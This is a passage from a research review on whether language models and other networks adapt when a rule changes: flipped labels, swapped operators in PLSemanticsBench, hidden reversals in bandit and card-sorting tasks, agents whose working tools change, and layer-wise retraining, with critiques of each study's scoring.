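These experiments stop at eight billion parameters, and flipped-label tests of the strongest current text models are hard to find. Bigelow and colleagues did test a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on their personality questions, and it changed its answers after far fewer examples than the smaller models needed. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pictures from four categories with meaningless labels. All four learned the labels, reaching between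 50% and 89% accuracy in the eight-example setting, where guessing would give 25%. Those labels had no earlier meaning to override, so the test doesn't show how completely such models would follow a flip. Even with ordinary labels, which created no conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% to 12% after a handful of correct examples and only partly recovered as more were added.

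## Telling a language model that a symbol now means something else

A model that sees flipped labels has to work out the new mapping from examples. An experimenter can instead state the new rule in the prompt, for instance that "+" now means subtract. This tests only whether the model can apply a rule that conflicts with what it learned in pretraining.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues built eleven "counterfactual" tasks of this kind, each of which kept the procedure of a familiar task but changed one of its conditions. In base-9 addition, for example, 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 is one nine plus two. A model that still carries at ten answers 61. In ThonPy, an invented version of the programming language Python, lists start at position 1 instead of 0, so item 1 of the list [4, 7, 9] is 4, not 7.

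Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

The researchers could not tell from their comprehension checks whether a model failed at base 9 because it lacked practice or because it was used to carrying at ten. To study familiarity, they included bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, alongside the rarer 9 and 11. But all four bases conflict with the habit of carrying at ten, so separating the two causes requires a third condition with unfamiliar symbols.

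### A programming language with exchanged operators

PLSemanticsBench, which Thimmaiah and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, has such an arm. Its programs are in a small C-like language. The prompt contains the language's formal rules, one worked example and a program, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

In the swapped arm, operators trade meanings in pairs: plus with minus, times with divide, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the novel arm, characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, and the rules give each character the meaning of what it replaces.

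| Line | Standard rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | x is 7 | x is 7 |
| y = x − 2 | y is 5 | y is 9 |
| z = y * 3 | z is 15 | z is 3 |

Unlike accuracy alone, the final value of z shows which symbols a model misread. A model that follows the old rules gets 15. One that applies the new meaning of the minus sign but still multiplies gets 27. One that still subtracts but then divides gets 1, because the language rounds 5/3 down.

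Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations. The small-step notation has 78 rules, each covering one elementary operation. For the second line of the program, the model looks up x, applies the rule for the minus sign, and stores the result. The K notation has 36 rules that combine some of these steps.

The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match a formal rule to one of five English descriptions, or a description to one of five rules. The wrong options were mostly similar to the right one. Most models scored near 100% in all three arms. The prompt for the main task also seems to have demonstrated the change, because its worked example adds 10 and 23 to get 33 using the symbol for addition, which is the minus sign under the swapped rules.

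### Results on short programs

The 162 human-written programs have a median of 19 lines. The table gives the percentage of these programs for which each model got every variable right under the small-step rules. All four models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Novel | Novelty cost | Conflict cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 12 | 79 |
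| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | −1 | 2 |

QwQ could evidently follow the supplied rules, since it got 86% of the programs right with symbols it could hardly have known. Its low score of 7% with swapped symbols is therefore due almost entirely to interference from the old meanings. Gemini didn't have this problem, so a stated rule can override a very well-practised meaning. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the lower scores don't show what current models can do.

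The standard arm is a poor test of whether a model follows rules. Without any rules in the prompt, these models got between 93% and 100% of the programs right, because they had learned how such languages work. Only the other two arms require the rules, and even in the novel arm a model might infer some symbols' meanings from how programs are usually written. In a loop that counts upwards, for instance, the symbol between i and 1 is probably a plus.

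Reasoning step by step did not help ordinary models overcome the symbols' old meanings. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got 25% of the standard programs right when it answered directly and 77% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning also raised its score from 12% to 48% with novel symbols, but lowered it from 5% to 2% with swapped symbols. The extra steps presumably let the model carry out the familiar operations more reliably, even where the new definitions made those operations wrong.

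Conflict lowered Llama's accuracy by only 7 points when it answered directly, compared with 46 when it reasoned. Its accuracy when answering directly was already low without conflict, so the smaller drop doesn't show that it is more flexible without reasoning.

### The notation matters

Under the K rules, QwQ scored 71% on the same programs with swapped symbols, ten times its score under the small-step rules. Its conflict cost was 11 points, compared with 79 under the small-step rules. How strongly QwQ holds to the old meanings therefore depends on which rules it is given.

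One possible reason is that the small-step rules define the program's signs using ordinary arithmetic signs. The standard rule for addition sets v3 = v1 + v2 above a line and replaces the program's v1 + v2 with v3 below it. After the swap, the plus sign still means addition above the line but subtraction below it, so the model has to distinguish two meanings of the same character. The K rules write the arithmetic operation as "+Int" instead. This can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did worse under the K rules (41%) than under the small-step rules (63%).

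Another task suggests that the swap hurts models' ability to compute with a rule more than their ability to find it. In this task, the model lists, in order, the rules that apply to a single statement, and doesn't have to track changing variables. Under the small-step rules, QwQ's accuracy was 49% in the standard arm and 44% in the swapped arm, a drop of 5 points, compared with 91 points when it had to compute the final values. A model can find the right rule by looking for the program's symbol in the list, so it has to override the symbol's usual meaning only when it computes the result.

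Thimmaiah and colleagues interpret the drops in this task as a sign that the models still rely on the symbols' old meanings. The results with novel symbols give little support for this under the small-step rules, where every model except Gemini did at least as well with swapped symbols as with novel ones. They give more support under the K rules, where o3-mini scored 65% with swapped symbols and 84% with novel ones.

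### Gemini on long programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues also used two sets of 165 longer programs. A language model translated one set from programming contest solutions, and a random program generator produced the other. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under the K rules.

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps when run | Standard | Swapped | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
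| Translated | 106 | 180 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Generated | 794 | 190 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

Gemini scores 26% on generated programs with swapped symbols, 71 points below its 97% on human-written ones. Length and complexity alone account for much of this gap, because the score also falls by 31 points when all symbols keep their standard meanings. Within the generated programs, novelty lowers the score by 20 points (from 69% to 49%), and conflict with the old meanings lowers it by another 23 (from 49% to 26%). The old meanings therefore affect Gemini in long programs, although they had no measurable effect in short ones.

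Such an effect could arise simply because a long program offers more chances to slip. Suppose that Gemini reverted to an old meaning with the same small probability at every step. That probability would have to be about 0.5% to lower its accuracy on the generated programs from 69% to 26% over 190 steps. The same rate would lower its accuracy on the translated programs from 94% to 37% over their typical 180 steps, but Gemini scored 85%. The generated programs would need about nine times as many exchanged operators per step to explain the difference. They probably do have more, since the generator writes sums of up to six terms. But their text is also far longer and their loops are nested six deep instead of one, which may make it harder for Gemini to keep applying the new rules.

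How much of the drop in score comes from novelty and how much from conflict is less certain than how much comes from length. Under the small-step rules, Gemini scored 69% on the generated programs in the standard arm, 39% in the swapped arm and 47% in the novel arm, so conflict accounts for only 8 points. The split also depends on the scoring method. Under the K rules, Gemini got 94% of the individual variables right in the standard arm, 53% in the swapped arm and 85% in the novel arm, so by this measure novelty accounts for 9 points and conflict for 32.

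The novel arm also makes the programs longer. With GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer, the typical generated program grows from 9,183 tokens to 19,016 when the rare characters replace the usual symbols. Some of the accuracy drop attributed to novelty may therefore come from length, in which case the drop attributed to conflict is an underestimate. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this by using single-token symbols, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the human-written programs hardly changed, going from 8.4% to 7.0%. But GPT-4o-mini already fails over 90% of these short programs, so its results can't show how much the extra tokens hurt Gemini on long ones.

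### A score that allows ignoring the swap

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, published in October 2026, gives models an easier task with the same programs. The model only has to decide whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule it breaks. The researchers made five faulty copies of each of 491 working programs. One copy has a "break" command outside any loop, and another has a "continue" command there. Of the other three, one divides by zero, one computes a remainder with zero as the divisor, and one uses a variable that does not exist.

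The tests covered open models only. On the human-written programs, the median drop was 32 points with novel symbols and 19 with swapped ones, whereas in PLSemanticsBench swapped symbols caused the larger drop. This might suggest that old meanings matter less than unfamiliarity when the task is simple.

The choice of errors is a better explanation. Of the five errors, the swap directly affects only division by zero. It leaves "break", "continue" and the remainder sign unchanged, and it doesn't affect whether a variable exists. In the swapped program, division by zero appears with a multiplication sign, as in 3045 * 0, which looks harmless if the model still reads * as multiplication. The novel arm, by contrast, replaces the symbols for four of the five errors.

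A model that ignored the swap could therefore be right about the working program and four of its five faulty copies, or 83%. The best score on human-written programs with swapped symbols was 81%. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 99% to 77% under the K rules when the symbols were swapped, but only to 98% when they were novel. Its 77% doesn't show that it partly followed the new rules, because a model that ignored them could have scored slightly higher.

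The scores for individual error types fit this explanation. Accuracy on division by zero drops under the swapped rules, and DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's most common mistake is to accept a faulty program as a working one. To measure how well a model follows the swapped meanings, an experimenter would have to score the division errors separately or choose errors that all depend on a swapped symbol.

### New rules in plain language

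*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tests the same conflict in everyday words. It gives language models a commentary on a penalty shoot-out with five shots per team and asks who won. In one version, a team scores by missing the net. In another, the team with the lowest score wins. The remaining versions replace points with cars or ice cream, or have the teams shoot a net at a ball. One version combines this reversal with scoring for misses.

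The two reasoning models answered 100% of the questions correctly, and the twelve others about 90%. Only some of the versions test whether a model can override its usual rule, because a team with more ice creams wins just as a team with more points does. But when misses score, the usual winner loses. If each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, the two teams tie in 252 of 1,024 cases, so a model that didn't apply this rule would be right only about 25% of the time.

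The twelve models included GPT-4o-mini, which got 3% of the swapped programs right under the small-step rules even when it wrote out its working. The shoot-out has one changed rule, stated in a sentence, and ten events to count. Models that fail badly on swapped operators seem able to follow a contrary rule when there is little else to keep track of.

Albright and colleagues also report that scores fell when the prompt included three solved examples. However, they drew both the examples and the test questions for these prompts from the half of the questions that had been hardest for models, while the prompts without examples used all the questions. The drop may reflect harder questions rather than harm from the examples. A fair comparison would use the same test questions with and without examples.

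Models had more trouble with stated rules in mathematics. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on mathematics, then gave them problems in which an invented rule replaced a real one. For example, a problem might require addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 and not 14. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the three-billion-parameter model.

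In one example the researchers examined, the model ignored the new order of operations and used the usual one. They call this definitive evidence that it recites what it knows instead of reasoning, but one example can't establish that for the whole set. The experiment also had no condition that introduced an unfamiliar operation, so we can't tell how much of the drop in performance comes from the rule being new and how much from its conflict with the usual one. Faulty problems explain little of the drop, since three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable.

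### Letters in a new order

A dispute about letter-string analogies depends on what else becomes harder when the rule changes. In these problems, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the solver has to change "i j k" in the same way, to "i j l". Shuffling the alphabet keeps the puzzle but changes which letter follows which. Suppose the new alphabet begins k d r a m f s b. If "k d r" changes to "k d a", then "m f s" should change to "m f b". A solver who still uses the usual order answers "m f t".

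In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models analogy problems that used either an alphabet in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places or an alphabet of symbols. Following Wu and colleagues, they also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one, to check that they had understood the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell take the models' failures on the analogy problems as a sign that the models lack the abstract understanding that lets people solve them.

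In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu had replied to earlier work by Lewis and Mitchell and other critics, arguing that GPT-4 had trouble with counting positions in an unfamiliar list, not with analogies. Counting matters most when the letters are more than one place apart. In the alphabet above, "k r m" might change to "k r s", with the last letter moving two places. To change "d a f" in the same way, the solver has to find the letter two places after f, which is b.

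When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did, but it did significantly worse without code. GPT-4 used the code only to turn letters into their positions. In the example, the code turns "k r m" into 1 3 5. That sequence changes to 1 3 7, so "d a f", or 2 4 6, should change to 2 4 8. The model still had to recognise the relation and apply it to the new case.

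This is good evidence against the view that GPT-4 could not solve the analogies at all. Giving the model this help also seems fair, since people can count along a printed alphabet. The comprehension checks don't answer the objection, because a model can find the next letter in a list without being able to count two places along it.

But turning letters into numbers removes two difficulties. The model no longer has to count along the list, and it no longer works with letters whose usual order might mislead it. So the success with code doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle. An alphabet of unfamiliar symbols, like the one Lewis and Mitchell included, requires just as much counting but has no usual order to interfere. If a model without code does worse on shuffled letters than on symbols it can read equally well, the usual order is part of the problem. If it does equally badly on both,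 Webb and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible.

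## Changing the rule without telling the model

When the experimenter changes the rule without saying so in the prompt, the model has to detect the change from its failures, some of which are due to chance, and then find the new rule. Most tests of this adapt tasks designed for animals or patients. The prompt lists the model's earlier choices and their outcomes, and the weights stay fixed, so any adaptation has to happen in context.

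### Two planets

In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three language models play a space explorer choosing between planets E and V. Each choice won or lost 100 gold coins. In one state, E won 80% of the time and V 20%. A second state swapped these odds, and in a third, the tie, both planets won half the time. The state changed once the model had made the target choice (the better planet, except in the tie) in at least seven of its last ten trials, or after 16 trials if it had not.

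Under the fixed schedule, the states cycled from E better to a tie to V better, then back to E better. Under the random schedule, the next state was equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 runs of 250 trials under each schedule. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times, but no signal marked each change. The model had to answer with only a single letter.

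The lose-shift rate in the table is how often the learner changed planets right after a loss.

| Learner and schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration (trials) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.63 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.39 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.24 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.05 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.34 | 120 |
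| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.90 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.87 | 137 |

After a win, all three models stayed with the same planet more than 93% of the time. After a loss, they switched much less often than people did, and DeepSeek hardly ever switched. Staying after one loss is often right, because even the better planet loses one time in five. But no state lasted longer than 16 trials, so a player who switches after only one loss in thirty will usually switch too late.

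The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from another study, apparently one by Schaaf and colleagues (2023), and Wang and colleagues don't say how many people took part or whether the human task switched in the same way. The human perseveration of 2.87 trials is at least plausible, since an ideal observer that put the odds of a switch at 1 to 9 would need about 3.3 trials.

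The rewards were not high, although Wang and colleagues write that high total reward can coexist with rigid behaviour. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so a player who chose by coin toss on every trial would win 125 times on average. Under the fixed schedule, GPT-5.2 won fewer times than that, and DeepSeek won far fewer. DeepSeek probably reacted so late that it often switched to the better planet just as the state changed again.

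Wang and colleagues fitted reinforcement-learning models to the language models' choices to explain their rigidity. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's fitted learning rate was 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses, as its lose-shift rate would suggest. Gemini's rates were about equal (0.25 and 0.26), so its rigidity was explained in this fit by a strong tendency to choose whichever planet had the slightly higher value. But this explanation depends on which reinforcement-learning model is fitted. In a version where each outcome also changed the value of the other planet, Gemini's learning rate for losses was less than half its rate for wins.

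### What the perseveration score counted

Wang and colleagues found that perseveration rose under the random schedule, and concluded that unpredictability makes the models more rigid. The way they scored perseveration may account for much of the rise.

Their score counts the consecutive trials, starting at the switch, on which the model picks the planet that was better in the last state without a tie. Suppose E is better, then the planets tie, then E is better again. A model that keeps choosing E after the second switch is choosing correctly, but each of those choices counts as perseveration. This cannot happen in the fixed cycle, where the tie always leads from E to V. Under the random schedule, half of the states with a better planet follow a tie, and half of those repeat the state before the tie, so about a quarter of the scored switches are returns, where the old choice is correct.

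The count must also have continued after the state ended, because DeepSeek's means of 19.63 and 27.39 are higher than 16 trials, the length of the longest state. A model that never leaves E would add trials to its score until the end of the run, including those on which E had become the better planet again, so a few such runs could raise the mean considerably.

If perseveration after genuine reversals was the same under both schedules, the returns would need to average about 18 trials for Gemini and 22 for GPT-5.2 to account for the whole increase. That seems possible, because a model already on the right planet might stay there for ten trials until the state changes, then take another seven or more to react. The returns also help explain why the models won more under the random schedule, since staying put was right more often. Wang and colleagues could drop the returns and stop each count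 at the end of its state to find out whether unpredictability makes models more rigid.

The lose-shift rates avoid both problems because they use only pairs of trials within one state. Under the random schedule, they fell slightly for Gemini and GPT-5.2 and rose slightly for DeepSeek, so they only weakly support a general increase in rigidity.

### Predicting a switch and making one

A model can also predict other learners' choices well without being able to reverse its own. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and proposed using it to simulate participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a choice between two options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time. The odds reversed without warning after 50 trials.

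When Centaur was given the record of a simulated learner's choices, it predicted the next choice better than the original Llama did. But when it made its own choices, its reversal was weak and varied greatly between runs, and in some runs it never left the old option. The original Llama reversed more clearly. Namazova and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials, because a learner changes its choice on only a few. An average over all trials therefore gives almost no weight to the switch, which is what the experiment is meant to study.

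### A rule that stops being true

Behaviour analysts have long known that people who follow a stated rule respond less to changes in the outcomes of their choices. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, looked for the same effect in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played rock–paper–scissors and chose an opponent, Sam or Alex, for each round. For the first 40 rounds, one opponent, say Sam, was easier to beat, and the model won 70% of its rounds against Sam, tied 15% and lost 15%. For the next 40 rounds, Alex was easier to beat. Some prompts included a statement that was true at first, such as that Sam was not very good at the game.

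All four models adapted less well to the change when given this sentence. GPT-5.2 and Grok were almost completely rigid, while Claude and Gemini responded more to the new odds. Letting the models reason at length before choosing had limited effects that varied by model.

Some delay is reasonable, since a user's description of Sam is evidence too, but that can't justify ignoring the change for 40 rounds. Suppose the switch reversed Sam's odds, so that the model now won 15% of the time against Sam and lost 70%. Each loss would multiply the odds of a switch by about 4.7. Even an observer who began with odds of a million to one against a switch would need only nine more losses than wins to change its mind, which takes about 16 rounds on average. The rigid models may have read the sentence as a hint about whom the user wanted them to play, or they may have given a line in the prompt more weight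 than any number of results.

### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The experimenter doesn't say which attribute counts, only whether each match is correct. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning. Because the possible rules are few and familiar, the test measures how quickly a participant switches from one known rule to another, and is a poor measure of how they learn an unfamiliar mapping.

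*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) included the test in its NeuroCognition benchmark. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row. The easy version had three rules, each used twice, and the hard version added background colour as a fourth. The score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses the participant needed, or zero if the rule was unfinished. Ten models took the test with written descriptions of the cards and with pictures. Eleven people also took it, once without a record of their earlier moves and once with the full record that the models always had.

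| Participant | Text, three rules | Text, four rules | Pictures, three rules | Pictures, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.764 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.230 | 0.233 | 0.420 | 0.071 |
| People, no record | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.737 |
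| People, with record | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The best scores are closer to perfect than they look because, without a lucky match, a participant has to make an error to discover each switch. Someone who makes only one error at each of the five switches in the easy version gets 30 of 35 matches right and scores (1 + 5 × 5/6)/6, or 0.861. Gemini 3 Pro had the same average and accuracy with pictures, so it apparently changed rules as fast as the feedback allowed.

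A low score, however, can come from misreading the cards rather than from inflexibility. Grok 4.1 Fast switched rules about as well as GPT-5 when it read descriptions of the cards, but scored 0.107 with pictures of them. The rules and the feedback were the same, so it probably misread the pictures. Qwen3-VL is more likely to have a real problem with switching, since it scored only 0.230 with text. In that condition, when it could have gone back to a rule that feedback had already eliminated, it did so 73% of the time. It also made errors on 77% of the trials after it seemed to have found the right rule, so it had trouble keeping a rule as well as leaving one.

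The prompt stated that an error meant either a mistake or a changed rule, and it instructed the models to stick with the same attribute after a correct answer. The high scores therefore show that models can follow this strategy when the prompt describes it, but not that they would adopt it without those instructions.

### Earlier results on card sorting

Earlier studies disagree about how well models do. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, found that some models could do each of two tasks in separate conversations but could not switch between them within one, while others switched easily. In their study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 25.1% accurate after the rule changed from colour to shape. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), cites this result as a failure to abandon the old strategy. But guessing among four cards would give 25%,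 and a model that kept sorting by colour would have scored close to zero if each card matched by only one attribute. On its own, the result suggests guessing more than continued sorting by colour.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds, changing the rule after eight correct matches in a row. Both the people and the models knew that the rule could change. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many as the people.

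People's errors were mostly random, while most errors of the four better models were perseverative, meaning that they followed the old rule. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models think differently from people, but one would expect the same pattern from any very good player. Someone who never made an avoidable error would reach seven switches in 64 rounds and still make an old-rule error at each. Players who take longer to learn each rule reach fewer switches and have more time for random errors. To compare flexibility, one would have to leave out the first error after each switch and count only later old-rule errors.

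Centaur also did worse than people at card sorting, a task it had not been trained on. In Namazova and colleagues' test, it kept using a rule after negative feedback and abandoned one after positive feedback more often than people did.

### When the reliable tool stops working

The tasks so far offer a few options, and their prompts hint at changes. An agent at work has many tools, and nobody warns it that one might fail. Ye built a test of this situation in an agent harness, the software that gives a language model its tools, instructions and record of past actions.

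In the main version, a user repeatedly asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent must check the participants' preferences, find a free time and draft an email. It has three groups of five tools for finding a time. All fifteen take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at any moment. The others return a bare failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye copies the session and continues it in three ways: A works again (the reversal), C works for the first time (the novel shift), or B keeps working (the control). The reversal and novel-shift copies run for 25 turns and then split in three again.

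The copies share their first 40 turns, so any later difference between them comes from the switch or from chance. Ye ran 16 such trees for each of four models. The table shows how often the agents completed the task in the 25 turns after the first split.

| Agent | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
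| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every agent returned to A more easily than it found C, which had never worked before. When Ye swapped the groups' roles for GPT-5.5, the newly working group still got the smallest share of calls, so the difficulty came from the group's history, not its tools' names.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro settled on group A at the start and stayed with it throughout. At turn 41, when C began to work, it called two tools from A and noted "All failed." It then took an afternoon time from a time-zone comparison tool and drafted an email proposing it, although the user had asked for a morning time. It followed the same routine for the next 24 turns. In a similar run, MiMo made eight calls to A and B at the switch, up from three a turn just before it, and none to C.

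### A low score for a working agent

GPT-5.5 completed most of its tasks, but its average "set-shifting accuracy" was only 0.14, lower than DeepSeek's 0.38. Ye calculates this score from the share of tool calls that go to the working group after each switch, and multiplies the shares together:

set-shifting accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

An agent that calls one tool from each of the three groups on every turn has a share of 1/3. Even if it completes every task, it scores 1/9 (0.11) after two switches and 0.04 after three. GPT-5.5 behaved somewhat like this. It usually called the working group along with one or both of the others, and kept to a single routine in only 9% of the periods after a switch.

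So the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was stuck on an old tool, because in most runs it hadn't settled on a single tool before the switch to C. It was sending at least 80% of its calls to B in only 2 of 16 runs. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16. Whenever it missed C in those runs, it went back to B, which is perseveration in the usual sense. Six runs with Claude Opus 4.8 resembled GPT-5.5's after the switch to C, with 99% of tasks completed, but Claude sent 97% of its calls to A once A worked again.

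Calling several groups is a sensible precaution when tools can fail without warning and extra calls are fast and free. If calls are slow or expensive, an agent that finds the working group and stays with it is better. Ye recommends reporting completion separately from how many groups the agent calls, since the right balance depends on the use.

Tool descriptions also affect which tools the agent calls. In a version with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and an average of 1.15 groups when they presented them as competing providers. The one-service descriptions stated that the agent needed every group to get complete information, so its low accuracy in that case is partly a result of following the descriptions.

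### One instruction

Ye then added a short instruction to the prompt that told the model to keep using the tool that worked most recently, change groups as soon as it fails, and not mix groups within a turn. Harlow's monkeys acquired roughly this habit over hundreds of problems.

| Agent | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Missed the working group after a novel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
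| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

Part of GPT-5.5's increase from 0.14 to 0.86 comes from the scoring. Mixing groups had kept its score down, and the instruction forbids mixing. The last column is better evidence of improved adaptation, because it credits an agent that mixes groups as long as one of them works. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both stopped missing the new group altogether. In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek tried a tool from B at the switch, then one from A, then one from C, which worked, and used only C after that.

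The instruction doesn't reveal which group works or when the switch happens, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek must already have been able to detect a failure and search for an alternative. They didn't do so by default, when nobody told them how to react to failure. A test without the instruction measures that default behavior, not the limit of what the model can do. The default may matter more to someone deploying an agent, though, because an operator who doesn't expect tools to fail won't write the instruction.

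MiMo and Gemini Flash-Lite may be unable to track which tool worked last, or they may not follow this instruction over a long session. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but asking the models after each failure which group had last succeeded would help.

Clearer feedback did not have the same effect as the instruction. When failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one path through the tree fell from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.34. Only four or five runs used the new message, and the word "temporarily" may have encouraged the agents to retry the same tools. Still, the agents apparently detected that their tools were failing but needed a reason to respond to the failures.

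Two later tests found similar problems. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that type commands into a computer. They identified an assumption behind a successful run, such as where a tool is located, then changed the environment to make the assumption false while keeping the task solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the changed tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their strategy.

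*AdaExploreBench* (2026) makes agents discover hidden rules by exploring, then changes the rules without telling them. GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in Ye's test, reached 61.9% on the benchmark's main accuracy measure. Keeping the rules constant raised the average of eight models by close to 10%, and so did giving them enough evidence instead of making them look for it. The difficulty therefore comes partly from the hidden change and partly from having to discover the rules.

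Training may help an agent adapt better without an instruction in every prompt. When Singh and colleagues trained models on tasks with changed environments, the models handled changes they had not seen in training better, and their performance on the original tasks improved.

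## Looking inside a network for what the switch changed

A network that scores perfectly on held-out items may have either revised its rule or added an overlay like Ivan's "opposite". To find out which, an experimenter can freeze some of the network's weights and retrain the rest, read its activity at each layer, delete parts of it, or retrain it on the old mapping alongside a copy that never learned that mapping.

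### Retraining one layer at a time

The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple features such as edges, later layers combine these features, and the last layer turns the combinations into a score for each class. An experimenter can freeze every layer but one and train that layer on the new mapping to test whether changing it alone is enough for the network to learn the mapping.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and reversed the labels so that class y became 9 − y. They retrained it on a small set of relabelled photographs and tested it on others. Accuracy under the new labels rose from 0% before retraining to 85.9% when they retrained every layer, and to 93.8% when they retrained only the last one. When they corrupted the photographs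 instead of reversing the labels, retraining only the first block of layers worked best.

The last layer can carry out the whole reversal by exchanging its weights for class 0 with those for class 9, and so on. Retraining everything allows many changes that the reversal doesn't need. With little data, Lee and colleagues suggest, the network then overfits and loses useful knowledge. They also analyse a network with two layers and a single output,

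output = v · ReLU(Bx),

where x is the input, B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Replacing v with −v reverses every output, as it would for a cart-pole controller. Changing B may not be enough, because if every weight in v is positive, no choice of B can bring the output below zero.

A label reversal only requires a network to change the step from horse to label, however well it has learned to recognise horses. Adapting easily to the reversal is therefore not evidence that the network could revise what it knows about horses.

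The best layer to retrain isn't always the one that changed. Lee and colleagues added random noise to one part of a network's weights, then retrained one part at a time. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining that layer brought accuracy to 91.8%, but retraining the block before it worked just as well (92.0%). The method shows which changes would be sufficient, but ordinary training of the whole network may make different ones.

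### Early training that leaves a mark

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on defective data for some number of epochs (passes through the training set), then on normal data for 160 more. When the images were blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than without blur, up to three times as high. When the labels were permuted or the images were turned upside down, the length of the defective training made almost no difference to the final accuracy.

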